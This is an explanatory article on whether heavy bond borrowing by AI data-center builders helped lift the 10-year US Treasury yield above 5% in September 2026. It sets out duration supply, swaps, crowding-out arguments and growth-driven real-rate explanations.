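# Did AI borrowing push the 10-year Treasury yield above 5% in September 2026?

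## The 10-year Treasury yield and its rise above 5%

The 10-year Treasury note is a ten-year loan to the US government. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the note until the government repays it. Banks, companies and investors use that yield as a starting point for setting other interest rates, so a large move in it also affects people who don't own government bonds. The yield rose above 5% in September 2026 and stood near 5.12% on 24 September, the highest since July 2007.

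At the time, technology companies were selling record amounts of bonds to pay for the data centers that train and run AI systems. The largest builders, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Some investors and commentators thought this borrowing was raising the government's borrowing costs, because the companies and the government were borrowing from the same lenders. Others thought AI was raising interest rates in a healthier way, through the growth and investment it promised. A third group thought inflation, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the government's deficits explained the rise well enough without AI.

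### Price, yield and duration

The US Treasury sells new notes at auction. On 11 February 2026 it sold $42 billion of 10-year notes, for which investors had bid about $100 billion, according to its *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). Competitive bidders name the yield they would accept, and the Treasury takes the lowest first and works upward until it has sold everything. That day it stopped at 4.177%. Every buyer got that yield, even though half of the winning competitive bids, by amount, were at 4.110% or less.

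The note pays a fixed interest rate, called the coupon, of 4.125%. Because that was slightly lower than the 4.177% yield, buyers paid $99.58 for each $100 that the government will repay in 2036. A buyer collects $4.125 a year, in two instalments, and gains 42 cents at the end, which together yield 4.177% a year.

From then on the coupon is fixed while the price changes, so the yield rises when the price falls. For example, a bond that makes a single payment of $104 in a year yields 4% at a price of $100. If the price drops to $99, the buyer still collects $104, so the yield rises to about 5.05%. A 10-year note works the same way, but with more payments. Once new notes yield 5.12%, nobody will pay $99.58 for a note with a 4.125% coupon. With a full ten years to run, it would have to sell for about $92.29 to match their yield.

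An investor who bought in February and sold in late September would therefore have lost roughly 7% of the purchase price, before counting interest. The government still pays the same interest on that note. Its interest costs rise only as it sells new debt to replace old notes and cover deficits, which takes years. In *Surging Treasury yields expose a brutal truth*, Tully (2026) put the average rate on outstanding Treasuries of 5 to 30 years at 3.23% in May, when the government was paying about 4.7% on new 10-year notes.

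Investors measure a bond's interest-rate risk by its duration, which is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Duration is about 2 for a two-year note, 8 for a 10-year Treasury and 15 for a 30-year bond, because the holder of a longer bond keeps receiving the old coupon for longer. A billion dollars of 30-year bonds therefore carries about twice the interest-rate risk of a billion dollars of 10-year notes. The hyperscalers have sold a lot of long-dated debt, so the dollar total alone understates how much risk they have passed to investors.

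### Why mortgages and company bonds follow the 10-year yield

The US government has not defaulted on its Treasury debt, so the yield on that debt serves as the baseline for valuing securities with a higher risk of default, according to *How are benchmark borrowing costs measured?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Bankrate's *Ten-Year Treasury Constant Maturity* also describes the 10-year yield as a reference point for pricing corporate bonds.

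An investor who can get 5% from the government will not lend to a company for ten years at 5%, because the company might go bankrupt. The company has to offer a higher rate, and the difference is its credit spread. With a spread of one percentage point, it pays 6%. If the Treasury yield were 4.2%, the company would pay 5.2% without any change in its business.

Mortgages work in much the same way. The standard American home loan runs for 30 years, but most borrowers sell the house or refinance long before that, so lenders are usually repaid in closer to ten. Lenders also sell many of their loans to investors who could buy Treasuries instead. If the gap between mortgage rates and the 10-year yield holds steady, a rise of one percentage point in the yield adds one point to the rate on a new mortgage. On a $300,000 loan, going from 6.5% to 7.5% adds about $200 to the monthly payment. Free Press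 Journal's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Crosses 5%*, an Indian newspaper's account of that week, reports that US mortgage rates had already risen by mid-September. It adds that higher yields also weigh on share prices, because safe bonds become a better alternative to stocks and investors discount future company earnings at a higher rate.

In all of these cases, the Treasury yield influences the rates other borrowers pay. The claim about AI debt reverses the direction of influence. Economists use the term "crowding out" when one borrower's demand for funds raises borrowing costs for others, usually when a government borrows so much that companies must pay more. In 2026, some suspected that a handful of companies were borrowing enough to raise the US government's borrowing costs.

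### Two ways to split a yield

A yield of 5% is one number, but investors take it apart in two ways.

One way to split the 10-year yield is into expected short-term rates and a term premium. An investor with money to lend for ten years can buy a 10-year note, or lend for a few months at a time and renew the loan at the short-term rate on each renewal date. If investors expect short-term rates to average 4.3% over the decade and the 10-year note yields 5.0%, the expected-rate component is 4.3% and the term premium is the other 0.7 percentage points. The premium is the extra return for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. Investors want it because the long bond has more duration, so it can lose a lot of value before it matures, while the short loans can lose very little. The premium may grow because the future looks more uncertain, or because investors have to absorb more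 long bonds and will do so only at a lower price.

Nobody can observe either part directly, so economists estimate them from models and surveys. The models give different results, so the reliability of any statement about how far the term premium has moved depends on the model used.

The yield can also be split into expected inflation and the real yield, which is what remains after subtracting expected inflation. The real yield can be observed almost directly, because the Treasury also sells inflation-protected securities, whose principal rises with consumer prices, and publishes their yields every day. At the start of October the ordinary 10-year yield reached 5.34% and the 10-year real yield was around 2.9%, according to figures in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The difference, about 2.4 percentage points, is the breakeven inflation rate.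 If inflation averages 2.4% over the ten years, the two kinds of bond pay the same; if it averages more, the protected one returns more. Breakeven inflation is a decent but imperfect estimate of expected inflation, because it includes some compensation for uncertainty about inflation, and because protected securities are harder to trade, which distorts their yields a little.

The two splits divide the same yield in different ways, so adding a term premium to a real yield does not give the total. The 4.3% in the first example already includes expected inflation. Together, the splits help distinguish between explanations. If investors are struggling to absorb too many long bonds, the term premium should rise. If demand for investment rises across the economy, the real yield should rise. An inflation scare should raise the breakeven rate. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields,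 AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors Asian economies, used both splits to study the days on which hyperscalers announced new bonds.

### The path of the yield in 2026

Newspapers and official statistics often give different yields for the same day, which matters when the yield is close to a round number like 5%. The yield changes throughout the day as notes are traded, and an intraday high is the highest level it reaches, however briefly. For the official daily yield, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects the prices that buyers are quoting at or near 3:30 p.m., according to the US Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). The Treasury then fits a curve through the corresponding yields and reads off the value at exactly ten years. The quotations are indicative, so the official yield need not match any actual trade.

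The 10-year Treasury yield briefly touched 5% in trading in October 2023, but the highest official reading was 4.98%, according to The FRED Blog. Claims that the yield "first" passed 5% in 2026, or that it did so for the first time since 2023, may therefore be right or wrong depending on the series used.

The 10-year yield was well below 5% early in the year, at 4.177% in the February auction. It had climbed to 4.7% just before the Memorial Day weekend in late May. Tully is mistaken in calling this the highest yield since mid-2007, because it reached 4.98% in 2023. The description fits the 30-year Treasury bond, whose yield reached 5.2% in the same days, its highest in 19 years. Yields then fell slightly on news that the war with Iran might soon end.

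The climb resumed over the summer, slowly at first. Monthly averages of the official figure, from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, run as follows:

| Month (2026) | Average 10-year yield | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| June | 4.47% | |
| July | 4.60% | +13 basis points |
| August | 4.68% | +8 basis points |
| September | 4.99% | +31 basis points |
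| October | 5.13% | +14 basis points |

On 18 August the yield reached 4.748% in trading, the highest since January 2025, according to Wealth Professional's *Bond vigilantes stir as US 30-year yields climb to their highest mark*, which cites the Wall Street Journal and the trading platform Tradeweb. That was barely above the May peak. German 10-year yields were at their highest since 2011 on the same day, and long-term Canadian and Japanese yields were also unusually high, so an explanation that considers only American technology companies is incomplete.

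The average yield in September was 31 basis points higher than in August, a larger rise than the two previous increases combined. The Federal Reserve also raised its short-term rate that month. The Free Press Journal reported that the yield rose as high as 5.01% during trading on Monday 14 September and settled near 4.98%. The pattern was similar in October 2023, when an intraday value was just above 5% and a later one was just below it. Ten days after the September crossing, the yield was clearly above 5%, at about 5.12%. The official monthly average of 4.99% is consistent with a yield that was below 5% in the first half of September and above it for much of the second half.

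The yield peaked at 5.34% around 1 October. The News International describes this as the highest since 2002 but does not specify whether it was a closing value. The yield averaged 5.13% in October, so it spent much of the month well below its peak, though still above 5%.

The yield was about 94 basis points above its February auction level on 24 September, and about 116 above it at the peak. An effect of four or five basis points from AI borrowing could be real and still leave nearly all of the rise unexplained.

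### How AI borrowing came into the picture

For years the big technology companies paid for their data centers mostly out of profits. In the autumn of 2025 they began borrowing heavily in the bond market, as Barbuscia (2025) reported for Reuters in *Analysis-Jitters over AI spending set to grow*. A year later, according to *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* in Hürriyet Daily News, their cash reserves alone were no longer enough for them to compete. The article put the technology sector's borrowing at around $500 billion in nine months, up from almost nothing in 2024.

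General newspapers such as the Hindustan Times, a large Indian daily, soon connected this borrowing with the Treasury yield, though not consistently. On 3 September, the Hindustan Times' *Why is the US bond market under pressure?* (2026) named AI borrowing as one of four pressures, along with Japanese bond yields, Federal Reserve rates and $40 trillion of US government debt. Ten days later, its *Surging bond yields presage pain—and not just for bond investors* (2026) attributed the rise in yields to stubborn inflation, big public debts and "corporate demand for capital", which includes more than AI. On 15 September, the day after the yield first touched 5%, the summary of its *US 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%* (2026) listed oil prices, inflation, rising debt and the coming Federal Reserve decision, but not technology companies. By late September the paper had run an article on whether Big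 Tech's AI debt was pushing up US yields.

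## The view that AI bond sales push Treasury yields up

On 16 September 2026, two days after the 10-year yield touched 5% in trading, Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh told a reporter that yields had risen for three reasons: the economy had strengthened, the war with Iran was keeping fuel expensive, and the hyperscalers were raising money in the bond market. He said that "the competition for capital is real" and that it "partly explains the increase in yields". He did not list the federal deficit, which is the reason most bond investors give, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026).

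Warsh did not quantify "partly". His prepared remarks, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), mentioned business borrowing only as a sign that credit was still easy to get. Bond investors and three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have made the argument in more detail.

### Two sellers and one buyer

Suppose an insurance company has $1 billion to put into long bonds this month and would normally buy Treasuries. Alphabet, Google's parent, offers a bond of similar length at a slightly higher yield, so the insurer puts $400 million into that instead. The government's deficit hasn't changed, so the Treasury still has to sell the same quantity of notes. It now needs $400 million from investors who did not want the notes at the old price, so it has to accept bids at higher yields at the auction. David Lynch, interviewed for PBS's *Why Treasury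 yields are at 20 year highs and why it matters*, described governments "jostling with these major corporations to get scarce capital".

AI bond sales can draw money away from Treasuries only if investors regard the two as close substitutes. Some have good reason to, since Microsoft has a higher credit rating than the US government, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). Funds that track a broad bond index also hold Treasuries and investment-grade corporate bonds (those rated unlikely to default) in proportion to the amount outstanding, so when companies issue more, a smaller share of each fund goes to Treasuries. However, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) says that this direct competition weakens as hyperscaler bonds come to resemble ordinary corporate debt, which they had begun to do.

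US companies sold about $1.36 trillion of investment-grade bonds through July, 27% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the trade association SIFMA. Selling that much more debt would normally force companies to offer a wider credit spread, but spreads had barely moved while Treasury yields had climbed. In August, Wall Street veteran Ed Yardeni concluded that investors' money was going into corporate bonds and that Treasury yields "have had to rise to clear the market", as Ma (2026) reported in *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out'*. Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity Investments also called this "reverse crowding out".

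Steady spreads are weak evidence for Yardeni's account because rival explanations also predict them. An oil shock or a Federal Reserve rate rise can lift Treasury and corporate yields together and leave the spread about where it was. Yardeni also cited purchases by private investors abroad, who spent a net $390 billion on US corporate bonds over 12 months, against $329 billion on Treasury notes and bonds. Those figures don't establish that the money would have gone into Treasuries if the hyperscalers had not sold bonds.

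Fund managers who hold the view tend to put it more cautiously. Yulia Alekseeva, head of fixed income at MissionSquare Investments, told Axios that corporate bonds were "competing directly with long-dated Treasurys for investor demand". But Alekseeva thought investors could not move entirely out of Treasuries, because the corporate market is too small to absorb the money and many institutions face limits on credit risk. Tony Rodriguez of the asset manager Nuveen said the demand for capital was raising rates "for everybody globally". If that is right, it could help explain why yields also rose in Germany, Canada and Japan, which is otherwise a difficulty for the view. Investors move money between countries, and the hyperscalers also borrow abroad. Google recently sold 5.5 billion Australian dollars of bonds, including a 20-year bond at 6.98%, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests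 long-end UST demand* (2026). Such sales could plausibly push up foreign yields, though they are small compared with the government debt of the countries concerned.

### Why a fixed pool of savings is the wrong picture

The insurer example assumes that companies and governments borrow from a fixed sum of money. Roytburg also argues that there is only so much money to lend at any given time. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, an investment newsletter, objects that no such fixed sum exists, because banks create deposits when they lend and investors can rearrange what they own.

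The objection is that selling bonds moves money between accounts without using it up. When Meta sells $10 billion of 30-year bonds, the buyers pay with money in their bank accounts. Meta then pays builders, electricians and chipmakers, who put the money in their own accounts and could lend it to the government the next day. If a bank buys some of the bonds with newly created deposits, the total amount of money rises. Warsh himself, in his August speech *In Our Time* (2026), described "ever-expanding pools of capital" flowing into AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount.

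But the sale still leaves investors as a group with $10 billion more in 30-year bonds, which lose a lot of value when interest rates rise. The builders and chipmakers mostly want cash to pay wages and suppliers, so they won't take on that risk. Other investors have to, and they all have limits on how much they will hold. Insurers and pension funds want long bonds to match payments they owe decades from now, but only enough to match those payments. Bond funds keep their duration close to that of an index. Banks and hedge funds can hold more, but they have to finance the position and survive the losses if yields jump. Once these investors hold as much as they want, they will buy more only at a lower price, which means a higher yield.

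The newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS accepts that AI bond sales can push Treasury yields up because investors' willingness to bear long-term interest-rate risk runs short, so the pressure should appear in the term premium. But it considers the effect far too small to explain the rise in yields, citing a comparison by the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville in which the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market.

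If the argument is about risk rather than money, the length of a loan matters as well as its size. A company that borrows $10 billion for thirty years takes the same amount of cash from lenders as one that borrows $10 billion for three months, but it leaves them with much more interest-rate risk.

### Ten-year equivalents

Bond traders compare debts of different maturities by converting them into ten-year equivalents. A debt's ten-year equivalent is the amount of 10-year Treasury notes that would lose the same sum if yields rose. It equals the size of the debt times its duration, divided by the duration of a 10-year note.

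A new 30-year corporate bond yielding 5.5% has a duration of about 14.6, compared with about 7.8 for a new 10-year Treasury note yielding 5%. An investor would need about $19 billion of the notes to take on the same interest-rate risk as $10 billion of the bonds.

| $10 billion of debt | Duration | Loss if yields rise one point | Ten-year equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-rate loan, reset every three months | 0.25 or less | $25 million or less | $0.3 billion or less |
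| 5-year note at 5% | 4.4 | $440 million | $5.6 billion |
| 10-year note at 5% | 7.8 | $780 million | $10 billion |
| 30-year bond at 5.5% | 14.6 | $1.46 billion | $18.7 billion |

The floating-rate loan has almost no duration because its interest rate follows the market. When rates rise, the lender soon collects more interest, so the loan keeps its value. A company that borrows at a floating rate therefore adds almost nothing to the supply of interest-rate risk, as long as it leaves the loan as it is.

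### The three channels in the Dallas Fed study

*How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a February 2026 paper by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, describes three ways in which data center financing could add to the interest-rate risk that investors must hold. All three work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas but wrote in their own names. They started from estimates that data centers would need $3 trillion to $5 trillion over the next three to five years, and said builders had already spent $500 billion to $600 billion since 2023.

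The most visible channel is the sale of long-dated corporate bonds. A data center's buildings and power equipment last for decades, and their income does not rise and fall with interest rates over the business cycle. A company that financed them at a floating rate would see its profits swing whenever the Federal Reserve changed rates, so it prefers to fix its interest cost for a long time. Long-term debt is an imperfect match for the whole data center, since the big technology companies write off their chips over five or six years. Even so, their bond sales were large and mostly long-dated, so each billion dollars sold carried as much interest-rate risk as more than a billion dollars of ten-year bonds.

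The second channel is the interest-rate swap, which involves no bond sale. Much of the money for data centers comes from private lenders, who prefer floating rates. A data center's owner can take a floating-rate loan and then fix its cost with a swap. Say the owner borrows $1 billion at the short-term market rate plus 2.5 percentage points. In a ten-year swap with a bank's trading desk, it agrees to pay a fixed 4.5% on the same sum and to receive the short-term rate. The short-term rate it receives cancels the one it owes the lender, so it pays 4.5% plus 2.5%, or 7%, however the short-term rate moves.

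The trading desk on the other side now receives 4.5% for ten years and pays the short-term rate. It gains if rates fall and loses if they rise, as if it had bought a 10-year note with short-term borrowed money. It does not want to keep that risk, so it sells Treasuries to offset it or looks for an investor to take over the fixed side. Either way, an investor ends up with about $1 billion of ten-year interest-rate risk that did not exist before, even though nobody has issued a long bond. De Vere and colleagues call this synthetic duration supply. Market participants told them it may have reached $50 billion or more in ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, because nobody publishes a record of which swaps belong to data centers.

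The third channel depends on what banks do with their own bonds. Financial firms sold about 38% of all investment-grade bonds in 2025. They mostly sell fixed-rate bonds but prefer to owe floating rates, so they use swaps to receive a fixed rate and pay a floating one, the reverse of what a data center owner does. Suppose a bank sells $1 billion of ten-year bonds to a pension fund, then enters such a swap with a dealer. The dealer now pays the bank a fixed rate and needs someone else to pay it one. Often this is a hedge fund that has bought Treasuries with borrowed money and wants to shed the interest-rate risk.

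After these trades, the hedge fund owns a Treasury note but carries little of its interest-rate risk, the bank owes a floating rate, and the pension fund carries ten years of interest-rate risk. In effect, the pension fund has taken on the Treasury note's interest-rate risk by buying the bank's bond, and the bank's borrowing has not added to the total amount of interest-rate risk.

If Oracle sells the $1 billion of bonds instead of the bank, the pension fund buys them, but Oracle wants a fixed rate and so does no swap. The hedge fund loses the counterparty that would have taken on its interest-rate risk. Companies have sold no more bonds than before, but investors have to absorb another $1 billion of ten-year risk, so Treasury prices have to fall until someone is willing to hold it.

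De Vere and colleagues called this displacement of banks "conceivable" but did not estimate its size. The later growth in corporate bond sales suggests that in 2026 the technology companies' bonds mainly added to what other companies were selling. Some banks may still have held back from selling bonds, but the first two channels probably matter more.

### One eighth of the Treasury's supply

When De Vere and colleagues wrote their paper, Wall Street forecasts of AI-related investment-grade bond sales in 2026 centered on $300 billion. De Vere and colleagues estimated that this could equal as much as $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, or about an eighth of the duration that the Treasury would supply through its own sales, which implies a Treasury total near $2.9 trillion. The ratio of 360 to 300 implies an average duration of a little over 9, which means a mixture of maturities. If the companies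 had sold only 30-year bonds, $300 billion would have equaled about $560 billion in ten-year equivalents.

The estimate went up during the year. In June, Ramaswamy put AI-related issuance at roughly 15% of the duration in total Treasury issuance and called it "a huge number", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*. Oracle, once a minor seller of long-term debt, had become one of the largest suppliers of duration among investment-grade companies. Ramaswamy also thought swap activity had probably grown beyond $50 billion a quarter. Lenders often set internal limits on how much long-dated debt they hold from one company, so a borrower that reaches those limits may sell shorter or floating-rate debt and lengthen it with swaps. A count of long bonds would miss the duration added by those swaps.

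The Treasury sold $540 billion of 10-year notes in the past year, according to BNN Bloomberg. The $360 billion is two-thirds of that, but the Treasury also sells other maturities, and the 15% figure covers them all. Thomas Urano of the investment firm Sage Advisory compared AI capital spending to a federal stimulus or infrastructure program. The comparison is fair in scale, but the companies pay for much of the spending out of profits, which adds no duration to the bond market.

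An additional eighth, or 15%, is probably enough to have some effect on yields. MSCI doubts that the effect is large but still expects one whenever issuance is heavy, because investors spread their money across all the bonds on offer. The size of the effect is harder to determine, and De Vere and colleagues did not convert their estimate into basis points of yield.

### Looking for the effect in swap rates

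They did look for signs of it in market prices, but long-term yields rise when investors have to take on more interest-rate risk, whoever supplies it. A rise in the 30-year yield relative to the 10-year yield could come from the government's deficit as easily as from borrowing to build data centers.

The yield curve steepens both when the Treasury sells more long bonds and when data center owners rush to pay fixed rates in swaps, but swap rates can be used to tell the two apart. The swap rate is the fixed rate in a standard swap, and it normally stays close to the Treasury yield of the same length. Treasury sales put pressure on Treasuries first, so Treasury yields rise relative to swap rates, whereas a rush to pay fixed rates puts pressure on the swap market first, so swap rates rise relative to Treasury yields.

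Many other things affect the slope of the curve between 10 and 30 years and the gap between 30-year Treasury yields and swap rates. De Vere and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive each one was to the 10-year term premium, which should rise with duration supply from any source, and whether that sensitivity had changed. If AI financing had become important, the slope should have become more sensitive to the term premium and the gap less sensitive. They repeated the exercise with three standard estimates of the term premium.

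The slope became more sensitive on all three, while the sensitivity of the gap fell on two and rose modestly on the third. De Vere and colleagues read this mixed result as a sign of the divergence they were looking for, which seems reasonable. But it is weak evidence by itself, because bank regulation and Federal Reserve policy also affect the gap, and a change in either could produce a similar pattern. The test also doesn't estimate the size of the effect, only its direction. And by the study's own logic, supply that arrives through swaps raises swap rates more than Treasury yields, so only part of the pressure reaches Treasury yields.

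The study came out on 10 February, the day before the Treasury sold 10-year notes at 4.177%. Nearly all of the climb to 5.12% came afterwards, so the study couldn't test what caused it. It does describe a mechanism that could have contributed to the climb, and gives some evidence that the mechanism was already at work.

### Borrowers who don't mind the price

How far yields rise also depends on how borrowers respond. Most companies borrow less when interest rates rise. A manufacturer that expects a new factory to earn 7% a year will shelve it if its borrowing rate goes from 5.5% to 6.5%, which leaves more money for other borrowers. But a company that expects a data center to earn 20% a year will build it at either rate.

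Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) on 20 August that much of the corporate issuance was "almost yield-agnostic" because the hyperscalers expected such high returns from AI: "They don't really care what they're paying." The US government doesn't cut its borrowing much when yields rise either, because it has to cover whatever deficit Congress leaves it. If two large sellers of long bonds barely respond to yields, yields have to rise until other borrowers drop out of the market or enough new buyers appear. A given amount of extra debt then raises yields more than it would if every borrower cut back a little.

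A note from the Goldman Sachs trading desk, quoted in Pound Sterling Live (2026), follows the same reasoning. The desk calls interest rates "increasingly a supply problem, not necessarily a central bank discipline problem". It attributes the supply to large government deficits and to AI capital spending that could pass $1 trillion a year and is increasingly funded by borrowing. The desk does not separate the two effects, so the note is better support for a general glut of bonds than for a large effect from AI. The desk also expects the private sector to do most of the cutting back, since "Governments rarely volunteer austerity". On that view, AI companies and the government together crowd out other private borrowers, which is closer to the textbook account than to Yardeni's.

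Calling the hyperscalers "yield-agnostic" is probably an exaggeration, because they have other ways to raise money. Alphabet, for example, announced an $80 billion share sale in 2026. BNY's analysts also call the hyperscalers price-insensitive, but they think the companies' borrowing in other currencies may reflect worry about how much more debt the dollar market can absorb.

Bessent thought it odd that the companies were borrowing for so long. If he were a chief financial officer, he would consider issuing debt of around five years, because AI should raise productivity, reduce inflation and bring interest rates down. If he is right, a company that sells a 30-year bond now locks in a high rate. Shorter borrowing would also help the Treasury. Five-year notes carry less than a third of the interest-rate risk of 30-year bonds, so the hyperscalers could raise the same cash and leave investors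 with far less duration to absorb. Bessent described the problem as a "short-term competition for capital".

That account suits a Treasury secretary, who would rather blame a temporary rush of private borrowing than the deficits the Treasury has to finance. But Bessent's actions were in line with it. The day before the interview, the Treasury raised the limit on its buybacks of long-dated government bonds, and Bessent cited heavy corporate issuance and thin August trading among the reasons. Buying back long bonds reduces the duration that investors hold if the Treasury funds the purchases by selling shorter debt. Yields fell on the announcement but regained most of the drop by the next morning.

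### What investors bought and sold

If AI bonds are displacing Treasuries, investors should be shifting from Treasuries to corporate bonds. BNY, a bank that holds securities for large investors, compared their holdings of long-dated Treasuries and investment-grade corporate bonds during 2026. Treasury holdings started the year above their 12-month level and declined from mid-June as corporate issuance surged. Banks and brokers cut their long-dated Treasuries by 12% and increased their corporate bonds by 9%.

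Some of that selling is close to automatic. A bank that takes in a hyperscaler's bond often wants to earn the credit spread without taking on the interest-rate risk. It therefore sells Treasuries of similar duration, so that if yields rise generally, its gain on the Treasury sale roughly offsets its loss on the bond. The corporate bond sale then leads directly to Treasury sales, even if confidence in the government hasn't changed.

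Other groups fit this view less well. Pension funds, endowments and similar owners also cut their Treasuries, but they were the only group that did not add corporate bonds, so they were not swapping one for the other. In November, Baird-Remba (2026) wrote in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* that insurers and pension funds were turning to technology companies' debt, which may be a later development or a shift within their corporate holdings. Investment managers raised their long Treasury holdings by more than 50%, from a smaller base.

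Treasury auctions also weakened a little. From April onward, the 30-year auctions ended at yields slightly above those at which the new bonds had been trading just beforehand, which suggests demand was weaker than traders had expected. The ratio of bids to bonds on offer fell gradually but stayed within its historical range. BNY concludes that hyperscaler issuance "may be modestly affecting" demand for long Treasuries. The holdings fit that conclusion, though investors who feared inflation might also have sold long Treasuries that summer.

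Few people who hold this view have said how much of the rise they attribute to AI bond sales. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING did, in an analysis that The News International summarized on 2 October. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, and only about a quarter of that fifth to the companies' debt issuance. That is about a twentieth of the rise, or about 5 of the 94 basis points between the February auction and 24 September. ING attributed most of the remaining AI effect to the faster productivity growth that investors expect from the technology, which could raise yields even if the hyperscalers paid for every data center in cash.

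## The view that AI investment raises real interest rates without crowding out Treasuries

Suppose Microsoft holds $50 billion of Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, and sells them to pay for a data center. It issues no debt, so investors have no new corporate bonds to buy. But other investors now have to hold the bills, and builders, electricians and chipmakers have $50 billion of new orders. If many companies do this at once, interest rates can rise for every borrower, including the government.

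Much the same happens if Microsoft uses profits it would otherwise have paid to shareholders, because the shareholders would have saved some of that money. People who hold this view think AI raises real interest rates through what companies want to build and what people expect to earn, and much less through how the companies pay for it.

### Saving, investment and the neutral rate

In any year, saving by households, companies and foreign lenders has to cover private investment and the government's deficit. The real interest rate helps keep the two sides equal, because a higher rate leads some people to save more and some companies to drop projects.

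Suppose savers save $5 trillion a year at a real rate of 2%, and companies and the government together want to use that much. Companies then decide to build an additional $500 billion of AI data centers. If each percentage-point rise in the real rate increases saving by $200 billion and reduces spending on other projects by $300 billion, the rate must rise to 3%. Savers then supply $5.2 trillion, of which $500 billion goes to data centers and $4.7 trillion to everything else. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If savers and other borrowers responded twice as strongly, the rate would rise by only half a point.

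Banks can create the money for a data center, but the supply of electricians and power stations is limited. When companies try to build more than the economy can supply, wages and prices rise, and the Federal Reserve has to raise its rate to keep inflation down. The neutral rate, or r-star, is the real short-term rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. An investment boom raises the neutral rate, so a Federal Reserve rate that used to be about right becomes too low.

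The 10-year Treasury yield can rise long before the Federal Reserve acts. If investors come to expect short-term rates to average half a percentage point higher over the decade, they will want about half a point more yield on a 10-year note. The increase should appear in the expected-rate component of the yield, not in the term premium.

The boom is large enough for this to be plausible. Spending plans announced by large US technology companies point to more than $1 trillion a year of desired investment, according to a commentary by the bond manager PIMCO on the website Advisor Perspectives. That is roughly 3% of US annual output, though some of it pays for imported equipment and data centers abroad. Foreign savers also finance part of the investment, which shifts some of the upward pressure on rates from the US to other countries.

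### Expected growth and the real rate

AI could also raise real interest rates by making people expect higher incomes. They would then have less reason to save now, and some would want to borrow to spend part of that future income early. They can't all do so, because the economy isn't producing more yet, so the real rate rises until enough of them are willing to wait.

Economists usually write this as r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly people want to keep consumption steady over time.

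The formula comes from a household choosing between spending a dollar today and saving it for a year. A dollar next year is worth less to the household for two reasons. The household prefers to have things sooner, which lowers the dollar's value by ρ percent. It will also be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less. The usual assumption is that each 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar γ percent less valuable, so consumption growth of g percent lowers its value by another γg percent. The household will save only if the interest rate makes up for both reductions.

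With ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2, or 4%. If AI raises expected growth to 2.5%, the real rate rises by 0.75 points to 4.75%. That increase is about four-fifths of the rise in the 10-year yield between the February auction and 24 September. An increase of only half a point in expected growth could therefore account for most of the rise in the yield without any increase in bond sales.

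### Why rates may respond less than the formula implies

The effect on the 10-year real yield is halved if the extra growth begins only in the sixth year. The extra growth then averages a quarter of a point over the decade, and the yield should rise by about 0.38 points. Only the rate that investors expect for the last five years of the decade would rise by the full 0.75 points.

Many households also can't borrow against their future income, because no bank will lend against a pay rise that AI might bring in 2033. Those who expect AI to take their jobs will probably save more. The formula can be extended to include uncertainty, as r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ², where σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about consumption growth. With γ at 1.5, doubling that uncertainty from 2% to 4% lowers the real rate by only about 0.14 points. But σ covers only the whole country's consumption, so the formula leaves out the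 much bigger risk faced by a worker who might lose a salary.

The distribution of the gains could matter even more. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy in which AI can automate most human labor and growth rises from 2% to 11%. With γ at 1.5, the simple formula would add 13.5 points to the real rate, but in Maresca's main calibration the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. The model has different kinds of households, and if the gains go mainly to shareholders, those who buy safe bonds may expect to consume less even while the economy grows quickly.

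The historical evidence is also mixed. Several older studies, mostly of short-term rates, found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. A newer cross-country study by Chow and colleagues found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Some central bankers also point to the late 1990s, when estimates of the neutral rate rose along with productivity. But PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, a July 2026 note, argues that 1990s technology raised incomes widely, whereas share prices now suggest that investors expect a narrower group to collect the gains.

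### Investment first, productivity later

Even if AI raises interest rates now, it could lower them later. While companies build data centers, they use workers, electricity and equipment but get little output. Once the data centers are running, businesses may be able to produce more with the same workers, which would hold down costs and prices. PIMCO's commentary on Advisor Perspectives says that investment demand and rising share prices call for tighter financial conditions today, and that higher productivity could allow easier ones later without adding to inflation. Treasury Secretary Bessent's advice to borrow for five years instead of thirty relies on the same expectation.

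If investors believed this fully, the boom might hardly move the 10-year yield. If they expected AI to raise short-term rates by one percentage point for three years and then lower them by half a point for the other seven, the average expected short-term rate over the decade would fall by 0.05 points. Anyone who blames AI investment for a much higher 10-year yield must therefore think that the boom will last for most of the decade, or that faster growth will keep real rates high after it ends.

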